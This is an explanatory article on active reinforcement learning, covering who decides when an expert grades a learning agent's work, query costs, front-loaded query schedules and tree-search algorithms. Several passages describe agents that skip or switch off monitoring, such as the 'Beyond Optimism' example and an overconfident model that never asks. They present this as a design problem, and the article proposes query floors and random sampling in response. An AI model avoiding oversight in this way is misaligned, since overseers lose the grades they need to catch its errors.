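# Who should decide when a learning agent's reward is checked: agent-chosen and overseer-mandated queries

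## Who decides when an expert grades the agent's work

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent does something, receives a number for how well it did, and adjusts itself so that behaviour with high numbers becomes more likely. In a board game, the rules determine who won, so no one has to judge the result. Much useful work has no such rule, and an expert has to judge what the agent produced. Experts are expensive, so most of what the agent does in training is never graded. Either the agent or its overseers can decide which pieces of work the expert grades, and at what point in training.

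### A language model that writes long reports

Suppose a company is training a language model to write long research reports, and a specialist needs an hour to grade one. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes this kind of training, in which a model learns by reinforcement learning to search for evidence and write long reports from it. Rubrics (checklists of what a good report on the question must contain) take the place of a reader's judgment.

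The language model is the agent. Each *episode* is a single step in which it receives a request and writes a report. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) also treats question answering as a one-step reinforcement learning problem, though a designer could instead count every search and every paragraph as a step. The agent's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it writes each possible report in response to any request. Training changes the policy to increase a number called the *reward*. The true reward here is the specialist's grade.

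Most reports get no grade from an expert, so a *reward model* usually scores them. This second model learns from the judgments experts have already made and predicts how they would judge work they haven't seen. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the usual notation, $r(y,x)$, for the score the reward model assigns to response $y$ for prompt $x$. Training in mathematics and code often doesn't need a reward model, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests, but a research report has no answer key.

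A *query* is a request to see the true reward, or an expert's judgment, for something the agent did. The *query cost*, written $c$, is the cost of one query in the same units as reward. For the report writer, the company has to decide how many points on the grading scale an hour of a specialist's time is worth, because the task doesn't determine this.

Expert grading takes a lot of time. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare unlabelled work by AI models and human professionals, and each comparison took over an hour on average. They sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three graders look at each sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Measuring one model once therefore takes around 2,000 expert hours, if each comparison is a separate sitting. At an hour per report, grading 10,000 reports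 from a training run would take one specialist about five years of full-time work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to draft one. Review took about 24 times as long as drafting, and a faster model would increase that ratio.

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader, which they do not consider a full substitute for the experts. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

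### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) begins with a medical trial comparing two cheap treatments. Having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 for each further patient, and after 200 patients the measured difference is tiny, so the question is whether to continue. This question doesn't arise in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent sees the reward for every action at no cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, had already introduced a version of the problem, called *active reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees a reward only if it pays a query cost.

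Formally, Schulze and Evans define such a problem as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \tau, c)$. $S$ is the set of states, meaning the situations the agent can be in, and $A$ the set of actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, $R$ gives the reward for each action in each state, $\tau$ is the number of time steps, and $c>0$ is the query cost. The agent starts out knowing all of this except $P$ and $R$. At step $t$ it picks a pair $(i_t, a_t)$: an action $a_t$, and a switch $i_t$ that is 1 if the agent queries and 0 if it does not. Its return is

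$$\text{Return}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big( R(s_t, a_t) - i_t\,c \big).$$

The sum includes every reward, whether or not the agent sees it, so bad grades still count against an agent that never queries.

Suppose the model has 100 reports to write, each graded from 0 to 1, and each query subtracts $c = 0.2$ from its return. Its usual style earns 0.5 per report. Another style would earn 0.7, but the model does not know that. If it never queries and keeps its usual style, its return is 50. If it tries each style on five reports, queries all ten, and writes the other 90 in the better style, its rewards total 69 and the queries subtract 2, for a return of 67. If it makes the same switch but queries all 100 reports, its return is 49, slightly less than if it had never queried.

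When $c$ is very large relative to the rewards at stake, the agent should never query and rely instead on what it already believes. When $c$ is close to zero, it can query every time and use an ordinary algorithm. In between, it has to weigh $c$ against the *value of information*, the expected gain in future reward from knowing a query's answer before acting. Krueger and colleagues call measuring that value the central question of the field. In the simplest version of the problem, the best plan is to query for a while and then stop for good.

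Active learning, an older field, also has an algorithm pick the examples it wants labelled, but its aim is an accurate predictor. An agent in active reinforcement learning seeks reward, so it gains nothing from knowledge that cannot raise its reward. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess. Every game starts there, so knowing that position's reward could not change any move. The agent would therefore never query it, though an overseer might still want to know it.

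Krueger and colleagues assume that the answer arrives at once and that the agent can query only what it is doing at that moment. Neither assumption holds for the report writer, because a grade takes at least an hour and the company can have last month's stored reports graded. A more basic mismatch is that the formula describes an agent whose objective includes rewards it never sees. A language model in training adjusts only to the numbers that reach the training algorithm, so a report with neither a grade nor an estimated grade has no effect on the policy.

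### Random labels and labels on request

A few months before that workshop, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a looser version of the problem, called *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is evaluated on all of them. Much of the discussion came from an informal essay that co-author Paul Christiano had published in May 2016.

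The episodes whose reward the agent sees can be selected in two ways. With random labels, they are selected by chance. Each random label is an *overseer-mandated query*, one that the overseer's rule requires regardless of what the agent estimates. With labels on request, the agent makes an *agent-chosen query*, asking to see the reward wherever that would help its learning most.

In both versions, a simple solution is to discard the ungraded episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. Amodei and colleagues take this as the baseline and expect it to be very slow. If the specialist grades 500 reports out of 10,000, the baseline learns nothing from the other 9,500. Their goal is an agent that learns almost as fast as if every episode had a label. Such an agent needs easily checked signs that predict the true reward, and some knowledge of when to trust them. Their example is an office-cleaning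 robot whose true reward is a detailed human evaluation. The robot might learn that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the evaluation well, and later that a check for visible dirt does nearly as well. For the report writer, one such sign might be whether the cited sources exist.

Amodei and colleagues found the on-request version the most interesting because well-chosen questions can reduce both the number of requests and the training time. Most moments in a task are ordinary, so a random sample mostly contains those. They suggest that an agent playing an Atari game could ask how many points it earned when an enemy ship blew up, ask again for a bigger ship, and might work out the reward structure from a handful of answers. For random labels, they proposed a simpler experiment to test whether an agent that balances a pole can learn nearly as quickly when it sees the reward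 on a random 10% of episodes instead of all of them.

They also hoped for better incentives. An agent with few true grades has reason to collect as much easily obtained feedback as it can, and hiding a mess under the rug would only make that feedback useless for estimating the true reward. Like the return formula, this assumes that unseen rewards matter to the agent.

The on-request version doesn't penalize the agent for asking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) identifies active reinforcement learning as the line of work that includes a penalty for queries in the reward. More often, the overseer limits the number of labels and an algorithm decides how to use them.

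### How many queries, when, and on which cases

An overseer who proposes to "let the agent decide" could be giving the agent control over how many queries to make, when to make them, or which cases to query. In active reinforcement learning, the agent controls all three because it sets the switch $i_t$ at each step. In other research, these decisions are separate.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for simulated robots that learn from a teacher's judgements of which of two clips shows better behaviour. They fixed the total number of queries in advance and varied their timing. A uniform schedule puts the same number of queries in every session. A decaying schedule shrinks the number roughly in proportion to $T/(t+T)$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the length of an episode, and an increasing schedule grows it in proportion to $(T+t)/T$. Compared with the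 uniform schedule, the decaying schedule doubled the first batch of queries and the increasing one halved it. Moving queries earlier or later brought no big gain on most tasks, though the simulated teacher in that test made no mistakes and never changed its standards. A separate experiment varied which pairs of clips the teacher saw, such as random pairs or those on which the reward model was least certain.

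Research on which cases to label usually fixes the number of labels in advance and doesn't consider when to request them. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) start with a budget of $B$ labels and a stored set of experience without rewards, and look for the $B$ states whose rewards, once known, lead to the best policy. With $|S|$ states there are $\binom{|S|}{B}$ candidate sets, or 15,504 for 20 reports and five grades. Any stored state can be selected, whereas an agent in active reinforcement learning has to reach a state before it can query there. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) adopts the same formulation but uses the labels to train a reward model, which brings it closer to the report writer's situation.

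The company could also split the decisions with an algorithm. It might buy 500 grades, require ten a week for fifty weeks, and let the algorithm choose which ten reports to grade each week. If the algorithm chose useful reports, that would be little evidence about whether it should also decide when grading ends.

### The chooser is usually an algorithm

In most language-model training, a selection algorithm ranks the model's outputs using numbers it draws from the model, then sends the highest-ranked ones for labelling. Describing this as an agent choosing its queries is misleading, because the model does not stop its work to ask for help and may have no way of asking.

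Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, give an elaborate example for reasoning problems whose true answers are costly to obtain. The model answers each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes a provisional label. A small neural network estimates how likely that label is to be right from the model's internal activations, the spread of its answers and their length. The labels rated most reliable are used for training. For the remaining problems, a second network estimates how much the true label would change the training signal. The method requests true labels where it expects the largest change, for up to 20% of the problems, and drops the rest.

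*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler rule for training on preferences. The rule picks the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain, then the pairs of responses whose implied rewards are furthest apart, with the same number of labels in every round.

Both methods produce agent-chosen queries, since the term covers any query that comes from the learning agent or from an algorithm acting on the agent's estimates. Unlike the agent, a selection algorithm is not rewarded for a good grade. But its inputs come from the model, so a confident mistake can rank low and go ungraded unless earlier true labels have corrected the ranking, as Wang and colleagues intend their labels to do.

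### The design question

*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a problem similar to the company's, except that the teacher gave advice on the next move instead of grades. The student was a program learning to play Pac-Man. Under the best rule, the teacher decided when to step in, and did so when a mistake would be serious and the student was about to make one. After 200 training games, this rule led to an average score of about 3,056, compared with 2,688 for the next best rule. However, the teacher had to watch the student constantly until the advice ran out. Rules that let the student ask for advice took less of the teacher's attention, but the student relied on its own noisy estimates to decide when to ask. The comparison somewhat favors the teacher, who had already mastered the game and could spot a bad move at a glance, whereas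 the specialist must spend an hour on a report to tell whether it is bad.

The company has to decide how much of the choice of what to grade to leave to the model, or to an algorithm that reads the model, and how much to fix by rule. The model's internal state holds information about where it is unsure that no specialist could get by skimming titles, and grading a report whose quality everyone could have predicted wastes an hour. Yet the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are weakest where it has learned least. Wang and colleagues found that a model training only on its own majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, as its errors reinforced themselves. A fixed rule keeps producing grades even when the model's estimates indicate that there is nothing left to learn. Those grades are wasted if the estimates are right, but they are the only way to find out if the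 estimates are wrong. The rule also keeps working if the model comes to do better by going ungraded. The company could combine the two approaches by letting an algorithm choose most of the cases while holding to a *query floor*, a minimum rate of queries that the agent cannot lower, perhaps with some of the reports drawn at random so that their selection cannot be predicted from the model's behaviour.

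## Working out when a reward-maximising agent asks and when it stops

An agent in active reinforcement learning asks only when it expects the answer to increase its future reward by more than the query cost $c$. The easiest version of the problem to analyse is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which the agent chooses from the same set of actions, called arms, at every step, and its choice does not affect the situation it faces next. The best schedule for a bandit is a *front-loaded schedule*, in which the agent makes all its queries at the start and stops at a point that depends on the answers.

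### One safe style and one risky style

Suppose the report writer has $n$ reports to write and can write each in one of two styles. The safe style earns 0.5 on every report. The risky style earns either 1 on every report or 0 on every report, and the model assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. A single query on a risky report reveals which possibility is true.

If the model never asks, it expects 0.5 per report in either style, or $0.5n$ in total. To ask, it must write a risky report, because it can query only what it is doing at that moment. That report earns 0.5 on average and the query subtracts $c$. For the other $n-1$ reports, the model keeps the risky style if the grade was 1 and switches to the safe style if it was 0, which averages 0.75 per report. Compared with never asking, it gains

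$$(0.5 - c) + 0.75(n-1) - 0.5n = 0.25(n-1) - c.$$

With $n = 100$ and $c = 5$, the gain is 19.75, averaged over two outcomes. If the risky style turns out to be good, the model finishes with 95. If it is bad, the model finishes with 44.5, which is less than the 50 it would have earned without asking.

Each report the model writes before asking lowers the gain by 0.25, since there is one report fewer on which to use the answer.

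| Reports left when the model asks | Expected gain from asking |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19.75 |
| 60 | 9.75 |
| 22 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.75 |

With 21 or fewer reports left, asking does not increase the agent's expected reward. Otherwise, the best plan is to ask on the first report and never again, since a second query could not reveal anything new.

The gain also depends on how sure the model already is. Suppose it gives the risky style a 90% chance of being good. Without asking, it would write every report in that style and expect 0.9 from each. Knowing the answer would raise this to 0.95, because the model would avoid the risky style in the 10% of cases where that style earns nothing. Over 99 reports the gain is 4.95, slightly less than the query cost of 5, so the model never asks. If the risky style is in fact bad, the model writes 100 reports that earn nothing and never finds out.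 An overseer who thought the two possibilities equally likely would value the same query at 19.75 after subtracting its cost. The overseer and the model agree about the cost and the arithmetic, but when the model controls the queries, its own odds determine whether it asks.

### Why a query gains nothing by waiting

Krueger and colleagues give a short argument for the front-loaded schedule. An agent that skips a query learns nothing, so at the next step it has the same information and less time to use the answer. A query that was not worth making earlier therefore cannot become worth making later.

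*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) gives a second argument. Suppose the agent decides whether to ask by applying a fixed rule to the answers it has seen so far. If it doesn't ask at one step, it gets no new answer, so the rule gives the same result at every later step and the agent never asks again. This is true whether the rule is good or bad. But the argument doesn't cover rules that depend on the step number, such as "ask on every tenth report", and an overseer's timetable is usually such a rule.

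An exchange argument covers those rules too. Take any plan that contains a step without a query followed by a step with one. At step $t$ the agent takes action $a$, whose average reward is $\mu_a$, and does not ask. At step $t+1$ it takes action $b$, whose average reward is $\mu_b$, and asks. The two steps together are worth

$$\mu_a + (\mu_b - c).$$

The agent could swap them, taking $b$ and asking at step $t$, then taking $a$ without asking at step $t+1$. The total is the same, and after both steps the agent has the same information as in the original order, so it can continue as planned. The swapped plan is therefore no worse, and it may be better, because the agent has the answer before it acts at step $t+1$ and can replace $a$ if the answer favours another action. Repeating the swap moves every query to the front.

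The agent must be able to tell at step $t$ that it would have asked about $b$ at step $t+1$. It can, because the unqueried step between the two decisions gives it no information that could change that decision. If the plan involves tossing a coin, the agent can toss it in advance.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, proved a general version of this result. For any policy, they construct one that makes all its queries first, then repeats a single action, and has an expected return at least as high. Say the original policy asks on steps 2, 5 and 6 of a ten-step run. The new policy simulates the original and carries out only those three steps, in the same order, so each choice still depends on the same earlier answers. The simulation also produces the seven actions that the original would have taken without asking. The new policy picks one of these at random and repeats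 it seven times, which on average earns the same as the original seven.

The construction by Schur and colleagues never uses the true rewards, so the result holds whatever they are, even if the agent's beliefs are wrong. Under the same conditions, an overseer who spread a fixed number of queries evenly over the run would lose just as much by getting answers later. This is a good argument for asking early, but it has little bearing on who should decide. An overseer can require early queries just as easily as an agent can choose them, and the proof does not guarantee that the agent will make enough of them. In the example with 90% confidence, the agent scheduled no queries.

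### What the argument assumes

The swap works only if rewards are stationary, the query cost is constant and known, the agent knows its horizon (the number of steps in the run), answers arrive at once, and the agent learns nothing about rewards without asking. It also requires that the same actions be available at both steps, which holds in bandits but not in most other problems.

With stationary rewards, $a$ and $b$ earn the same on average in either order, and an answer from step 1 is still true at step 50. If the specialist's standards can change, an early answer may go out of date.

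If the query cost can fall, the agent may do better to wait. In the safe-or-risky example, suppose a query costs 5 today and will cost 3 from the next report onwards. Waiting for one report loses 0.25 and saves 2, so the agent should wait. Schur and colleagues allow the query cost to differ between actions, provided each action's cost stays fixed and the agent knows it. They note that people can give feedback on a short factual answer easily, while judging a long legal argument can take an expert considerable effort. When similar actions have similar rewards, the agent can sometimes learn about an action with a high query cost by querying similar actions with lower costs instead. If a company let its model do this, the specialist might see mostly short reports.

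The horizon matters because it determines how long the agent can use an answer. In the safe-or-risky example, an agent with 21 reports left has no reason to ask. But if the company will use the model for another 10,000 reports after training, in whichever style the model has settled on, the same query is worth $0.25 \times 10{,}020 - 5 = 2{,}500$ to the company. An agent whose return ends with training does not count the benefit to those later reports.

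An agent that does not know its horizon may have good reason to begin asking late. If it expects to be shut down within 20 steps, it won't ask. If it is still running at step 1,000, it may reasonably expect a longer future than it did at the start, and a query may now be worthwhile. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, identified the relevant condition in an older problem where the agent sees every reward without asking and already knows all about one of its two arms. Pulling the known arm teaches it nothing, much like skipping a query. They proved that an agent that pulls the known arm once should keep pulling it if the weights on future rewards are "regular", meaning that the current step's share of all the remaining weight never falls. A fixed horizon and a constant discount rate both satisfy this condition, but it fails when the agent expects a longer future the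 longer it survives.

Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021), in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied agents that must do well however long the run lasts, and counted queries separately instead of subtracting a penalty for them from the reward. For the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward to grow more slowly than any power of the run length $T$, the agent must query each inferior arm a number of times that grows at least in proportion to $\ln T$. Going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 doubles that minimum, so queries become rarer but never stop. When two arms tie for best, the number of queries typically has to grow faster than $\ln T$, because no finite amount of evidence can distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference.

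Merlis and colleagues also explain why an agent that does not know the horizon cannot easily explore first and then stop. With an allowance of 500 queries, it should use all of them in a run of a million steps, but in a run of 300 it needs to save some steps for earning reward. Tucker and colleagues use one practical way around this, which is to assume a horizon and double it whenever the run goes past it. Each doubling makes information more valuable, so an agent that had stopped may start asking again. When they tested this on recorded data for choosing which news articles to show on Yahoo's front page, the doubling did not hurt performance.

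Delayed answers can break up the initial block of queries. If a grade takes an hour, the agent may submit one report for grading and write several more without asking, because the pending grade might make further queries unnecessary. When the grade arrives, it may start asking again. The swap argument fails here because the agent receives information between the step where it doesn't ask and the step where it does.

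Delay can also make an agent ask sooner, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows in a model of agents that lack a fact needed for a task. These agents need facts instead of grades, but they face a similar choice between searching old records and asking a person who is only sometimes free. In one example, the person is free half the time, the records contain the fact with probability 0.5, and the penalty for a search is a tenth of the penalty for sending a question. An agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent with one more piece of useful work should ask immediately and do that work while it waits. Asking immediately raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75.

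In another example from the same model, the agent can learn without asking, by searching records. The records contain the fact with probability 0.6, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. When the penalty for asking is at most 1.5 times the penalty for one period of delay, the agent asks at once. At 3 times it asks after one failed search, at 8 times after three, and at 60 times after six. A report writer might likewise examine easily checked evidence, such as whether its cited sources exist, before asking the specialist. An overseer who sees no early queries therefore can't conclude that the agent has decided never to ask.

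### Noisy grades and the cost of changing the agent's mind

In the safe-or-risky example, one answer was enough for the agent to choose. Real grades vary from one report to the next, so the agent needs several before it can tell which style is better. After ten grades for each style, an eleventh will rarely change which one looks better, so an agent that considers one query at a time values the next query at close to zero and stops too early. It needs to estimate the combined value of a series of further queries.

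Calculating this exactly is possible in principle. For rewards of 0 or 1, Krueger and colleagues note that the number of belief states an agent must consider grows as $n^{2K}$ for $K$ arms and $n$ steps. This is on the order of $10^8$ states for two arms and 100 steps, and $10^{48}$ for six arms and 10,000 steps.

Tucker and colleagues derive a simple approximation. Suppose that after $q$ graded steps the agent loses at most $k/\sqrt{q}$ per step by sometimes choosing the wrong arm, where $k$ depends on the number of arms and the learning algorithm. Over a run of $n$ steps, the queries and the mistakes together cost at most

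$$cq + \frac{nk}{\sqrt{q}}.$$

More queries increase the first term and reduce the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$q = \left(\frac{nk}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With $k = 1$, $c = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the agent should make about 292 queries, all at the start, and leave the other 97% of the run ungraded. If the run is eight times as long, it should make only four times as many queries, about 1,170, and the ungraded share grows to 98.5%. For a run of any given length, an eightfold increase in the query cost cuts the number of queries to a quarter.

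These figures also reflect how much harder a query cost makes the problem. The usual measure is *regret*, the expected loss compared with an agent that always takes the best action and never queries. In an ordinary bandit, where the agent sees the reward of each action it takes without querying, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as $n^{1/2}$. With a cost $c$ per query, it grows as $n^{2/3}$, and Tucker and colleagues proved that no algorithm can beat $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$ by more than a constant factor. The growth rates differ because of arms that are nearly equal. Trying the slightly worse arm in an ordinary bandit adds only the small gap between the two arms to the regret, whereas here every query adds the full $c$, however small the gap.

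Some differences are therefore too small to be worth resolving. Telling apart two arms whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$ takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ queries. The agent loses $c/\Delta^2$ by making those queries and $n\Delta$ by settling on the wrong arm. These losses are equal when $\Delta = (c/n)^{1/3}$, which is about 0.046 for $c = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the average rewards of two report styles differ by less than that on a scale from 0 to 1, the model does better to pick one and stop asking.

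A fixed number of queries takes no account of what the answers turn out to be. Krueger and colleagues proposed the *mind-changing cost heuristic*, which does. It estimates how many further queries it would take to change the agent's mind about which arm is best, and it continues only if that whole series seems worth its price. The estimate is

$$\hat{m} = \max\left\{1,\ \left\lceil 2 \min_i \big((T_i + 1)\,\hat{\Delta}_i\big)^2 \right\rceil \right\}.$$

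Here $T_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled arm $i$, and $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the estimated gap between that arm and the current favourite. The minimum selects the arm that could most easily overtake the favourite, and the brackets round up to a whole number.

If two arms have an estimated gap of 0.3 after 10 pulls of each, $(11 \times 0.3)^2 = 10.89$, which doubles and rounds up to 22 queries. If the estimated gap is still 0.3 after 20 pulls of each, $(21 \times 0.3)^2 = 39.69$, which gives 80 queries. A longer record is harder to overturn because each new answer moves the average less. To close the gap, the rival arm needs a lead of about $(T_i+1)\hat{\Delta}_i$ points in new results. If that lead arises by chance alone, the time it takes grows roughly with the square of the lead, as in a random walk.

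The agent queries if and only if

$$c\,\hat{m} < \alpha\, \widehat{\text{Regret}}_n(\hat{\imath}),$$

where the right-hand side contains the loss that the agent expects if it commits to its favourite arm $\hat{\imath}$ now and never asks again. The designer sets the constant $\alpha$, with larger values producing more queries. Suppose $c = 2$, $\alpha = 1$, and the agent expects to lose 0.01 per step over 10,000 remaining steps by committing now, or 100 in total. Changing its mind would cost 44 after 10 pulls per arm, so it keeps asking. After 20 pulls per arm it would cost 160, so the agent stops. In practice the expected loss also shrinks as the evidence accumulates, which brings the stopping point forward.

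The calculation is the same whether the agent's favourite is correct or mistaken. If the first 20 grades for each style happen to favour the worse style by 0.3, the agent estimates that it would need 80 more queries to discover its error, and it may decide not to make them. In Tucker and colleagues' tests with two arms, the heuristic committed earlier than their own rules and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. In Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material*, two of their own rules did better when a query cost 1 or less, and the heuristic did better when queries cost more. Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 steps at query costs of 2 and 50. It did not quite beat the best competing method at either cost, but its performance held up better than the others' when the cost changed.

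### Where the schedule bends

Most tasks have several states, and what the agent does in one affects which state it reaches next. The agent therefore can't always move a query about a state to an earlier step, because it may not have reached that state yet. Some states are also *unavoidable*, like the opening position in chess. The agent passes through them whatever policy it follows, so it never queries them. If the company's template adds the same summary box to every report, the model gains nothing from a grade on the box, however bad the box is.

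Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small problems in which the agent knows the map but not the rewards. In Late Fork, the agent walks along a single corridor and chooses between branches only at the end. It should query only at the fork, since it collects the corridor's rewards in any case. In Early Fork, the choice comes at the beginning, and each branch then continues for several steps. The agent should query everywhere, because every later reward helps show which branch is better. With two branches of four steps each, it has eight rewards to learn.

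In a version of Late Fork with two corridor steps before the fork, the ideal agent doesn't query on the first two steps, may query on the third, and repeats this pattern in the next episode. In a run of 20 episodes, an agent that Schulze and Evans built using tree search also had zero probability of querying in the corridor and a higher probability at the fork. The agent should still front-load its queries across episodes, because it can move a query at the fork to the fork in an earlier episode. But a graph of queries against time shows spikes instead of a solid block.

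Schulze and Evans also adapted the mind-changing cost heuristic to problems with several states. The agent queries whenever

$$c\,\mu < E\,(Q_{\max} - \bar{V}_t),$$

where $E$ is the number of episodes left, $Q_{\max}$ is the value of the best policy consistent with the evidence, $\bar{V}_t$ is the value of the best policy the agent knows, and $\mu$ replaces the estimate of how many queries it would take to change its mind. The designer has to tune $\mu$ by hand. Suppose $c = 0.5$, $\mu = 10$, and the agent earns 0.6 per episode out of a conceivable 1. It keeps asking until only 12 episodes remain, even if 0.6 is the best that anyone could achieve. The rule also makes no distinction between a corridor and a fork. In their tests it made far too many queries unless they tuned it separately for each type of problem.

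The first query may also come later than it would in a bandit. The agent can see where its actions lead without querying, so it can learn its environment's dynamics before it learns anything about rewards. Krueger and colleagues use a Y-shaped problem of length ten, where the path splits just before the end and only the last two states are worth querying. An agent that didn't know the layout would have to query all ten states to be sure of covering those two. If it first uses a couple of episodes to find where the path splits, it needs only two queries. An overseer watching only the queries would see none at first, even though the agent was preparing to ask.

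Once the agent knows both the map and the rewards, it has no reason to query. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the agent moves through a row of cells and can press a button to turn monitoring on or off. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell at the far right and leave monitoring off, because rewards count even when the agent doesn't see them. An agent that was wrong about which cell has the reward would also leave monitoring off if it was sure enough, so the overseer could not tell from their queries which agent was right.

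The requests the report writer receives also differ from one another. Tucker and colleagues show that when cases differ, an agent may skip a query on one and make a query on the next, even though it has learned nothing in between, because the second would teach it more. Under their rule, the agent calculates an upper limit on its future loss per step. It asks whenever the amount an answer would lower that limit, multiplied by the number of steps left, is at least $c$. An unusual request can therefore trigger a query long after the agent has stopped asking about familiar ones. But an answer that lowers the limit by 0.01 per step is worth 100 with 10,000 steps left and 1 with 100 left, so near the end of training even a very unusual request may go ungraded.

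## Building an agent that chooses its own queries

An agent has to work out the front-loaded schedule from its own estimates. Practical agents often get it wrong, usually by querying too little, and several standard algorithms never query at all.

### Why standard exploration methods never ask

A common way to make an agent explore is *optimism*. The agent adds a bonus to every reward it is unsure about and plans as though the inflated rewards were true. In the safe-or-risky example, an optimistic report writer assumes that the risky style earns 1, so it plans 100 risky reports for a return of 100. A query would lower the return to 95, so it plans no queries. Schulze and Evans point out that such an agent won't query in any problem, because it plans as if it already knew the rewards.

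In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards an agent observes correct its optimism. *Beyond Optimism* describes an agent that visits a cell, lowers its estimate when the reward disappoints, and tries another cell. Without a query, the agent doesn't see the reward and never lowers its estimate, so the report writer could produce 100 worthless reports and still assume that each earned 1.

*Thompson sampling* fails for the same reason. The agent picks a possible version of the world at random, favoring likelier ones, and plans as if that version were true. The report writer would assume half the time that the risky style is good and half the time that it is bad, but neither plan includes a query, so it would never receive grades or update those odds.

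Temporal-difference learning, the usual way to learn values by trial and error, estimates the return from each action in each state. Here it needs two estimates per action, one with a query and one without. The next state is the same either way, so the action with a query is always worth $c$ less, and the agent learns not to query. A query is useful because of what the agent learns from it, but the table of estimates doesn't represent what the agent knows. Random exploration produces some queries at first, but too few for actions that need many queries.

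### Why the next query can look worthless

An agent could estimate the value of information directly, one query at a time. Suppose the report writer's usual style always earns 0.5 per report. The writer has seen seven grades for a new style, three good (1) and four bad (0), and it treats the share of good grades so far as the probability that the next one will be good. One more good grade would bring the share to 4 out of 8, which only ties with the usual style. No single grade can change what the writer does, so it values the next query at zero.

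Two good grades in a row would raise the share to 5 out of 9, and the model would switch styles. This happens with probability $\tfrac{3}{7} \times \tfrac{4}{8}$, or 21%. Suppose the model queries once, and queries again only if the first grade is good. With 1,000 reports left afterwards, this plan gains about 11.9 on average and needs an average of 1.43 queries. At $c = 1$ the plan is clearly worthwhile, but an agent that looks only one query ahead never makes the first query.

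Economists trace this effect to a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains it geometrically. Each action is the best choice over a region of beliefs, and a little evidence usually leaves the agent in the same region. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies the same effect when an agent must choose the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. When there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally. A report writer with twenty untried styles and forty queries might do best to try only a few of the styles.

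### Searching over beliefs

The remedy is to treat the agent's belief as part of its situation. A query then leads somewhere different from the same action without one, because the agent arrives with a different belief, and ordinary planning can value the difference. An exact plan takes far too much computation, so Schulze and Evans approximated it with BAMCP, an algorithm that Guez, Silver and Dayan published in 2012 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Before each real action, BAMCP repeats the following steps many times:

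1. It draws one complete version of the world from the agent's current belief.
2. It moves down a tree of simulated futures, preferring branches with high average returns or few visits. Every action appears twice, with and without a query. A query subtracts $c$, and the tree then splits according to the reward the agent sees. Without a query the reward still counts, but the tree does not split on it.
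3. At the edge of the tree it adds one new node.
4. From there a quick, simple policy plays out the remaining steps without querying. This part is the *rollout*.
5. It averages the total return into every branch it passed through.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average, updates its belief and starts again. BAMCP converges on the ideal plan if it can run unlimited simulations, but with a realistic number the agent queries far too little. Schulze and Evans attribute this to the rollouts.

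Schulze and Evans describe a vicious circle in training the rollout policy. The policy learns from the real world, so it learns about rewards only if the agent queries. The agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns, which happens only if the rollout policy uses the answers. An untrained policy doesn't use them because it picks actions at random. Even after one simulated arm has given a reward on ten out of ten pulls, the policy is just as likely to choose the other arm.

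In the safe-or-risky example, if the model asks about the first of 100 reports and then uses the answer every time, its expected return is 69.75. If it asks and then picks styles at random, its expected return is 45, compared with 50 for never asking. For the query to break even, the simulation would have to use the answer on about a fifth of the remaining reports.

BAMCP++ adds two fixes. The first, *delayed tree expansion*, runs several rollouts from a new node before the search chooses among the actions there. A single noisy rollout can make a query look bad by chance, and the search may then rarely try it again, so averaging several rollouts reduces that risk. The second, *episodic rollouts*, gives each simulation its own copy of the rollout policy, which keeps learning from the simulated queries. If a simulated query shows that an arm has a high reward, the policy starts to choose that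 arm more often, and the return then reflects the benefit of the query. This learning makes the rollouts slower.

### Two arms, then larger problems

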